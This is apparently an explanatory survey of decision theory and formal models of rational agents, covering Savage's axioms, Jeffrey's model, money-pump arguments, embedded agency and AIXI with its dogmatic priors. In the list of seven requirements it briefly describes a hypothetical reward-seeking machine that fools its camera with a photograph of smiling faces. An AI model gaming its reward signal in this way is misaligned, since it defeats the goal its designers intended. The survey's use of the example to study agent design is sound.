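# Decision theory and the search for a general formal model of rational agents

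## What a general theory of rational agents must provide

Decision theory studies how a person, an organisation or a machine should choose when the outcome of each option is uncertain. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists work on it, and most start from the idea that the right choice depends on what the chooser believes and wants. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), call the normative part of the subject "a minimal account of rationality". It sets conditions on how beliefs and preferences must fit together but leaves aside whether the beliefs are reasonable or the desires good.

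Some researchers hold that a general theory of rational thinking first needs a formal model of an agent that covers what it believes, what it wants, and how it picks an action when it is part of the world it acts on. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the narrower claim that certain theoretical insights are needed before building AI systems whose mistakes could kill people.

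### Belief, utility and policy

An agent is anything that holds beliefs and goals and chooses among options on their basis. That covers people, and it can cover firms, animals and computer programs. Decision theorists usually represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how confident the agent is in each possibility. They represent its goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an act A and outcomes o:

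EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

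The order of the outcomes is not enough to determine whether the walker should take the umbrella. Briggs keeps the same order but changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which makes getting wet less bad. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities must therefore show how far apart the outcomes are, as well as which is better.

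The phrase "on the supposition that the agent does A" has two readings. Evidential decision theorists consider how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent did A, while causal decision theorists consider only what A would bring about. The two readings agree in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives any evidence of it. They differ when something has predicted the agent's choice.

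Often an agent learns something before it acts. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations. If the walker first hears one of two forecasts, "rain" or "dry", there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, follow the forecast, or do the reverse. With ten possible forecasts and the same two acts, there are 1,024. Some decision theories rank single acts and others rank policies. In certain problems, an agent that follows the best policy does something that looks wrong at the moment of acting.

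### Three uses of "rational"

Chater (2025) remarks in *Foundations of Rationality* that rationality is one of the most central and least well defined concepts in cognitive science. Some of the confusion comes from using one word for an ideal standard, a description of behaviour and a guide to design.

Wheeler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, separates normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories with an example from arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a short list of rules about the natural numbers, are a normative standard because they fix what counts as a correct sum. A psychologist's account of how people add is descriptive, and it can be a good theory even if those people make mistakes. A school curriculum is prescriptive. It aims at the normative standard but has to suit the pupils, so a course for six-year-olds would not teach addition from the axioms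 and would differ from a course for adults, even though the correct answers are the same.

Expected utility theory has served all three purposes. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard. Economists have often used it to describe or predict what people do, and Briggs notes that its predictions fail in many real situations, which leaves open whether people ought to maximise expected utility. Computer scientists use it as a design guide, since, as Chater observes, they typically see a program's computations as approximating some rationally justified computation.

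A single theory probably cannot do all of this at once. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of Bermúdez's arguments in *Decision Theory and Rationality* is that if preferences are simply whatever an agent's choices reveal, a demand for consistent preferences places no limit on what the agent may do in a new situation. Nor can it explain what causes the agent to choose as it does, so the theory keeps only some limited power to predict.

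Most proposals for a general model of an agent are ideal standards that their inventors hope will also help with design. Even as standards, the existing theories have gaps. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, judges that current norms of rationality still seem incomplete because they don't cover many questions that feel as though they should have a rational answer.

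### Separate and embedded agents

Many of the gaps have a common source, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain through two characters called Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but for any given game he knows what each sequence of presses would produce. He chooses by running through the possible inputs and picking the one with the highest reward. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not part of the game.

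Emmy is part of the real world she acts in, so she has no function that takes her possible actions as inputs and returns their outcomes. The action she will take is one of the facts about the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be. She is also made of the same material as everything around her. She can therefore improve herself, but her own parts can start to work against her, and the world may contain copies of her or other agents who can predict her.

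Alexei is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, whereas Emmy is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), call them "decoupled". The best-known mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and could not run on any computer.

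Nobody expects AIXI to run, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that every theory idealises. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an intractable model to understand something that also matters for tractable ones. They object that AIXI's idealisation removes what they want to understand. They argue that Emmy's problems are different in kind from Alexei's, so an approximate solution to his would not solve hers.

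Models of separate agents rely heavily on logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows an agent to be unsure which machine is in the box. But once the agent knows the machine, the theory requires it to know where the ball will come out, even if working that out would take years. A real reasoner can know exactly how the machine works and still have to guess, which is called logical uncertainty. Faster computers would not remove this uncertainty, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich logical theory.

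Realizability is the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true world, with a probability above zero. Game theorists say that such an agent's beliefs have a grain of truth. A Bayesian agent learns by shifting probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations, and it keeps one useful guarantee even without realizability. If it gives some predictor a starting weight of 1/1,024, its total logarithmic score will never fall more than ten bits behind that predictor's, however long they run. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, its estimate of a simple average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

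### Seven requirements

The seven requirements below are a synthesis of two works, neither of which lists them in this form. Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda covers six topics. Four concern agents that reason reliably: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The other two are goal specification and designs that tolerate their makers' errors. Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which they describe as "largely a refactoring" of the earlier agenda, covers decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, delegation to more capable successors, and conflict among an agent's own parts. All four authors were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their agreement is weak evidence that these are the right requirements. The synthesis leaves out most of their material on keeping a machine correctable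 and teaching it human values, which has more to do with building a safe agent than with saying what a rational one is.

1. A rule for what would follow from options not taken. An agent offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and certain that it will take the ten, gives probability zero to taking the five, so when it tries to work out the expected utility of the five by conditioning on that act it gets zero divided by zero. Briggs reports that the philosophers Spohn and Levi would avoid this by keeping beliefs about one's own act out of deliberation, but an agent that knows its own program may have such beliefs anyway. Soares and Fallenstein add a harder case, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. To imagine one copy cooperating while the other's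 move stays fixed is to imagine something that logic rules out. They also ask what should happen if the other player is only a near-copy that makes the same move 98% of the time.

2. Sensible belief and choice with limited computation. The statistician Leonard Savage saw this problem in his own theory: someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Thinking can also have physical effects. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a box from which an agent may take one prize, or ten if it can crack the box open with a very heavy calculation. A thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An agent that leaves its own computing out of its picture of the world will go for the ten prizes, overheat and get nothing.

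3. Learning in a world larger than any model the agent can hold. Cutting the hypotheses down to a manageable size does not help much, as Soares shows with a learner that considers only worlds needing at most t steps of computation between one observation and the next. Running through those worlds takes the learner itself more than t steps, so any world that contains it takes more than t steps too, and the learner gives probability zero to its own existence.

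4. Consistent reasoning about itself and about others who predict it. If two agents each decide what to do by simulating the other, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another simulation. In other cases no correct answer exists to be found. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read the map and make sure to prove it wrong.

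5. Grounds for trusting later or altered versions of itself. An agent cannot check a smarter successor by working out in advance everything the successor would do, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter. People manage something similar when they plan a drive through an unfamiliar city and leave the details to their future selves. In formal models it is hard to get the amount of trust right. Agents that trust their successors because they trust the output of their own reasoning run into inconsistency, and an agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever because it can always do it later.

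6. Goals about the world and not only about its own inputs. Soares's example is a machine that gets its reward when its camera shows smiling faces, and that puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. Stating the goal in terms of the world brings a further problem, which is finding the things the goal mentions inside the agent's model. Suppose that the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and that the agent's best physics turns out to describe quantum fields. Something in that model will correspond to atoms, but the match may be convoluted and full of borderline cases.

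7. A standard of success that some agent can meet and that rules out bad behaviour. A standard can be too strict. Decision theorists often require that nobody be able to offer an agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that only an agent who knows all the consequences of its beliefs can guard against every such set. It can also be too lax. Soares describes a button that costs 1 point when pressed, pays 10 points h steps later and takes away 100 on the step after that. An agent that always plans exactly h steps ahead will keep pressing it, losing 91 points each time, and by its own measure every press is a success.

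These requirements depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein think that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty is probably necessary both for learning about a world from inside it and for working out what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. A theory can also meet one requirement by assuming another away. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device. They let agents reason consistently about each other, but the agents that use them need unlimited computing power.

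## Savage's theory of expected utility

Most later proposals modify or react against the model that Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). Savage begins with choices because we can ask which of two options a person would take, but can't directly observe the probabilities they assign. He showed that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, that person acts as if maximising expected utility, with a definite probability for every event and a definite utility for every outcome.

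### States, outcomes and acts

A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person acting. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so the act and the state together determine the outcome. The table below, from Suppes's *The Measurement of Belief*, describes a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy before knowing whether it will rain.

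| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Buy 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| Buy 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

Suppose her utility is the number of dollars, and let p be her probability of rain. The expected utilities are 21 for 700 loaves, 24 − 5p for 800, and 26.5 − 9.5p for 900. Buying 900 is best if p is below 5/9, or about 0.56, buying 700 is best if p is above 0.6, and buying 800 is best in between. At p = 0.58, for instance, the expected utilities of buying 700, 800 and 900 are 21.00, 21.10 and 20.99. An observer who sees her buy 800 loaves can therefore infer that she puts the chance of rain between 56% and 60%. Savage's theorem makes this kind of inference possible even when the observer starts out knowing nothing about her utilities.

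People often don't know what an act would lead to, even in a given state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage doubles the number of states, distinguishing them by whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the rest. If a ruined omelette would force a further decision, he enlarges the list of acts to include "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", so his acts are already policies.

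### The axioms

Savage's first axiom is that a person's preferences among acts form a complete and transitive ordering. Completeness means that for any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, must like f at least as much as h.

Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Under the formal axiom, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them must depend only on their outcomes when it does occur. Changing the outcomes they share must not reverse that preference.

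Two further axioms separate beliefs from desires. The first is that learning that some event has occurred must not change which outcomes a person prefers. Savage counts a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a new racket, as outcomes. He doesn't count a bathing suit or a tennis racket, so if someone choosing between them for a picnic changes her mind when she hears there is no water nearby, she doesn't violate the axiom. The second is that the event a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If she would bet that the brown egg is good, rather than the white one, to win a dollar, she must do the same to win a penny. Savage takes this preference to be what "she thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good" means.

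The continuity axiom rules out infinitely important outcomes. If the person prefers act h to act g, she must be able to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that she would still prefer h to g if either act's outcome on any one event were replaced with any other outcome. The possible results of a long enough series of coin tosses would provide such events. Savage also assumes that the person isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and he adds a technical axiom to cover acts with infinitely many outcomes.

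### From choices to numbers

The proof builds the probabilities first. Suppose the distributor regards all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 593 of them, but would rather bet on any 595 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is about 0.58. More tosses give a finer measurement. Savage's continuity axiom removes the need for a perfectly fair coin, because it guarantees that the states can be divided into as many nearly equal pieces as the measurement requires.

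Once Savage has the probabilities, he can treat an act with finitely many outcomes as a gamble with known chances and follow John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their 1944 theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in a casino. An agent ranks gambles by expected utility if and only if her preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing. Continuity makes it possible to measure her utilities. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, an outcome has utility 0.7 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

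Putting the two steps together, Savage's theorem is that anyone who satisfies his axioms has a probability function P and a utility function U such that, for acts with finitely many outcomes,

f is at least as good as g if and only if Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × U(g(s)),

where each s is an event on which both acts have constant outcomes. P is unique, and U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Savage added in the second edition that he and Peter Fishburn had discovered, to his surprise, that the axioms also force utility to be bounded, so no series of outcomes can get better without limit.

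The theorem doesn't show that the person has these probabilities and utilities in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that her preferences might satisfy the axioms yet be disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might describe her thinking better.

It also does not show that anyone obeys the axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, revisit a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people took $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also took a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000), and the second requires the opposite. Koch and colleagues show that the same choices can satisfy von Neumann and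 Morgenstern's axioms if outcomes include what the rejected option would have paid, so that regret can affect utility. But if every difference in circumstances can count as a difference in outcome, hardly any behaviour breaks the axioms.

### Small worlds

In Savage's model, taken literally, each person makes only one decision, which is a plan for their whole life that covers every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people work with a "small world", a simplified problem with few states and outcomes. He admits that he cannot say how to choose a small world, and thinks it may be a matter of judgement and experience.

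Savage gives the example of Jones, who is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or to keep the money. Owning the convertible is worth much more to Jones if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, so what counts as an outcome in the small world of his decision is an uncertain prospect in the larger world.

Savage proved that this can distort the probabilities even when the small world satisfies every axiom. Suppose Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.5, and the convertible is worth 30 to him with the holiday and 10 without it. A ticket that wins him the convertible if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and one that wins it if he doesn't is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Someone who treats "winning the convertible" as a fixed outcome will conclude from Jones's bets that he thinks the holiday three times as likely as not, with a probability of 0.75.

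That figure doesn't lead him to a wrong choice while the convertible is the only prize. But suppose he must choose between a ticket that pays 10 in cash if he gets the holiday and one that pays 12 in cash if he doesn't. If the probability of the holiday is 0.75, the tickets have expected values of 7.5 and 3, so he should take the first. In the refined problem, their expected values are 5 and 6, so he should take the second.

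The distortion disappears if the events don't affect how much better one prize is than another, as with the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery. Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he couldn't find a practical test for it, and he called this "ground for caution". The difficulty is serious for a general theory of agents, because the test he did find requires comparing the small world with a complete description of the large one, which nobody has.

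### Acts with probabilities of their own

To use Savage's model, whoever writes the decision table must already know what each act would bring about in each state, and must choose states that the act doesn't influence. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to repair worn brakes, where the repair would lower her utility by 5 units and a crash would lower it by 100. The states "crash" and "no crash" are unsuitable because repairs make crashes less likely. If she uses them anyway, skipping the repair is better by 5 units in both states, so by the sure-thing principle she should skip it. She could instead use states such as "the brakes would fail if left alone", but then she has to know in advance how her acts lead to outcomes, which a theory of action might have explained.

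Richard Jeffrey's model, for which Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave an existence theorem, drops the division between acts and states. "I repair the brakes" is a proposition like "it rains", with a probability and a utility of its own. The utility of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × V(A and s)

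If the chance of a crash is 1% with the repair and 20% without it, repairing is worth 0.01 × (−105) + 0.99 × (−5) = −6, and not repairing is worth −20. The driver repairs her brakes without needing to find special states first. The same probabilities and utilities give the same answer however finely she divides up the possibilities, so Jones's trouble with coarse descriptions doesn't arise in this form.

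Jeffrey's agent also has fewer strange options to compare. Savage's proof uses acts that pair any state with any outcome, including one that yields a swim with friends even if the picnic is miles from water. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing the two models, gives the example of an act that would bring nuclear war if it rained. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel cannot occur. In his and Jeffrey's model, people can leave such things out of their preferences.

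The drawback is that preferences no longer fix the probabilities. Suppose that an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −1, and dry weather a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 1. The same preferences also fit a probability of 0.4 and a utility of −1.25 for rain, with 0.6 and about 0.83 for dry weather. In general, if the utilities average zero, one can multiply each P(A) by 1 + cV(A) and divide each V(A) by the same factor without changing the preferences, for any c small enough to keep the probabilities positive. The discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two remedies. One is to let the agent judge directly which of two propositions is more probable. The other is to assume unbounded utilities, which Savage's axioms forbid.

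Jeffrey's formula also treats the act as evidence, so it is a form of evidential decision theory. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already arranged the prizes according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Joyce (1999) thought the main foundational weakness of causal decision theory was that it lacked an adequate representation theorem, and he supplied one modelled on Bolker's. Both approaches now have such theorems, so we can't use the theorems to decide which is right. If an agent is certain that it won't do A, then P(A) = 0 and P(s | A) is undefined, as in the earlier choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill.

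### Bets on the digits of pi

Jeffrey's change doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience. Someone who hasn't computed some remote digit of pi might treat all ten possibilities as equally likely and pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7. Savage's axioms don't allow that. A state describes a way the world could be, and "the digit is 7" is true in every state or in none. Its probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and the ticket must be worth $10 or nothing.

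Savage knew this in 1954, when he listed the expansion of pi among the things a person might be uncertain about but called it anomalous because thinking alone could settle it. He considered treating calculation as another act to decide on, but suspected this would lead to an endless regress, presumably because deciding whether to calculate also takes calculation. In the 1967 article where he raised the bet on pi, which Wheeler quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went further and called some departures from the theory "even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and believed but couldn't prove that the attempt would end in paradox.

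Ian Hacking was more hopeful in the same year. He proposed to count something as possible for a person as long as she doesn't know it to be false, even if logic rules it out. The buyer of the ticket may then have a probability of 0.1, because she had no way of seeing that the bet was already won or lost. But her probabilities can now change merely because she thinks, and the weaker rules don't specify how they should change, so theories of belief without omniscience have to do so.

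Even an agent that knows all its probabilities may be unable to work out what to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable computation yields choices that comply with the axioms. Such agents have to approximate, or satisfice by settling for a good enough option.

### Can anyone who breaks the axioms be exploited?

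A common defence of the axioms is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and C to A. She holds A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She then holds A again but has lost $60.

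A candidate who knows the whole sequence can avoid this by stopping at C, because she foresees that if she takes B she will pay to get A back. Gustafsson changes the order of the offers so that foresight no longer protects her. The dean first proposes that she pay $20 to keep A and end the discussion. If she refuses, he offers her B, and if she refuses that, he offers a final choice between C and A. She knows she would choose C at the end, so refusing B would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and because she prefers A minus $20 to B, she pays.

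This is a good argument against circular preferences, but defending the theory this way requires a money pump for every axiom. Gustafsson thinks he has compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Thornley (2023) adds in *There are no coherence theorems* that exploitation doesn't appear in the theorems of Savage or of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Arguments about sure-loss bets do involve exploitation, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

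Completeness is the hardest of the axioms to defend. Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without it in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of them (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). Theories without completeness typically replace the single utility function with a set of them, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. Savage had guessed in 1954 that giving up completeness would prove a "blind alley", though he said that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

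Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even when a dollar comes with the egg. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, the added dollar would make her prefer the egg. This incompleteness seems to make her exploitable. If she starts with the egg and the dollar, she could swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

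Thornley replies that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. If she knows the trades in advance, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects her from every pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen formalised a similar rule in 2023.

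Gustafsson's argument assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach, and Thornley's policy violates this principle. Two people with the same preferences may both have to choose between the album and the plain egg. Under the policy, the one who earlier gave up the egg and the dollar must keep the album, while the other may take either. Gustafsson finds it hard to justify letting a lost option matter. Some of Thornley's critics object instead that an agent that remembers what it turned down looks, from the outside, as if it had complete preferences and was filling in the gaps as it went. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* asks for a concrete example of a highly capable, useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave stupidly.

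Thornley seems to have the stronger case. The critics concede that the agent avoids exploitation without starting with a complete ranking, and Gustafsson's principle is a substantive claim about rationality that an agent can reject without losing money. The money-pump argument is even weaker as a prediction. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, point out that money pumps are normative arguments, and that market data are needed to determine whether traders with incoherent beliefs do badly in real markets.

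### Which requirements the theory meets

Savage's theory is best at representing goals about the world. An outcome can include other people's well-being or anything else the person cares about, so utility doesn't have to depend on her sensory inputs. The theory also assigns a value to every option she doesn't take, but only because someone has already written the outcomes of those options into the table.

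Savage's theory completely fails the requirement of limited computation. It has no account of learning in a world too large to model, beyond the advice to choose a small world with good judgement. It also cannot represent an agent that reasons about itself or about others who predict it, because the states do not include the agent's own choice. Jeffrey's version lets an agent have beliefs about its own acts, but still assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of those beliefs. The question of trust in later selves does not arise in Savage's model, because the agent chooses one plan for life at the start.

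Savage's theory is both too strict and too lax as a standard of success. Bradley (2017), in *The Learning Agent*, makes this criticism of his own consistency-based theory, which requires too much of people with limited resources but doesn't require their beliefs to respond to the truth. Someone who is almost certain that the moon is made of cheese, and who bets accordingly, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

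## AIXI, an idealised learning agent

Savage's agent needs someone to list the possible states before it can decide anything. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as an attempt to do without the list. The agent starts out knowing only that some program could generate its environment, and has to learn the rest. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but wouldn't settle how to drive a car, because nobody has stated precisely what problem the driver is solving. Hutter proposes AIXI as such a statement.

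### Actions, percepts and programs

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it outputs an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept x_k, made up of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. Each action and percept may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent aims to maximise the sum of its rewards up to some final cycle m. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes, but neither can access the other's private memory. AIXI is therefore separate from its environment, like Alexei.

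An environment, in this picture, is a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI's hypotheses are all such programs, and a program that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ(q). Each extra bit halves the weight, as if someone had written the program by tossing a coin for every bit. Ray Solomonoff devised this universal prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but favours the simple ones. When a percept arrives, AIXI drops the programs that would have printed something else, and the others keep their relative weights. The weight of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

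ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q),

where the sum runs over every program q that prints x_1…x_m on reading a_1…a_m. In cycle k, AIXI then chooses

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term ξ weights each possible future by the programs that fit both that future and the past. The bracket is the total reward in that future. Each Σ averages over a percept, which the agent can't control, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The arg max at the front returns the action itself. Because the formula includes the agent's later choices, AIXI can value an action for what the agent would learn from it.

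### A calculation with three environments

Suppose that AIXI has ten cycles and two levers, that the left lever always pays 0.5, and that only two programs are in play. In the "dud" program, which is 2 bits long, the right lever pays nothing. In the "jackpot" program, which is 3 bits long, it pays 1 every time. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here.)

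Pulling the left lever throughout earns 5. One pull on the right lever reveals which program is running. If that pull gives a reward, AIXI stays with the right lever and earns 10 in total. Otherwise, it switches to the left lever and earns 4.5. The expected total from trying the right lever first is 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4.5 ≈ 6.33, so AIXI does this even though the left lever has the higher expected reward in the first cycle.

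Adding a 3-bit "trap" program, in which the right lever gives no reward and breaks both levers for good, changes the probabilities to 1/2 for the dud, 1/4 for the jackpot and 1/4 for the trap. Trying the right lever first is now worth 1/2 × 4.5 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 = 4.75, which is less than the 5 expected from the left lever, so AIXI pulls the left lever. All three programs predict the 0.5 it receives, so it learns nothing and makes the same choice in the next cycle. The left lever stays ahead by 0.25 however many cycles remain, so giving AIXI more cycles wouldn't change its choice. If the jackpot program is the true one, AIXI misses half of the available reward.

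### What AIXI learns, and in what sense it is optimal

Solomonoff proved that his predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones whenever those are computable. Its total expected squared error, over an infinite sequence, is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution. A version of this guarantee holds for AIXI's predictions of how much reward its own policy will bring, but its predictions about actions it never takes may stay wrong forever.

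In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved a more demanding result for agents of this type that consider only a limited class of environments. If a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in the class, the agent's policy does too.

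The class of all computable environments doesn't meet that condition. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both. Hutter argues that this is no fault of AIXI, since every agent would face the same problem. In 2003 he still expected AIXI to prove "universally optimal" in some sense that remained to be worked out.

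Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg developed a measure of intelligence in which an agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit applies to AIXI.

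Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of programs as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They then mix this environment with the usual prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% confident that disobeying the policy leads to what they call hell. While AIXI obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no observation can lower that confidence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099 per cycle on average. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 per cycle from doing nothing.

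They call this a dogmatic prior, and it can make AIXI follow very poor policies. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the prior enforces a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and average 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin flip would average about 1/2. The prior fails to enforce the policy only if AIXI considers nothing beyond the next reward.

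This undermines the claims that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the intelligence measure that uses the usual prior. If the measure uses a suitably chosen prior instead, "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. If a rival policy seems to do better than the original, some computable environment rewards the original forever and punishes the rival from the point where the two first differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of language.

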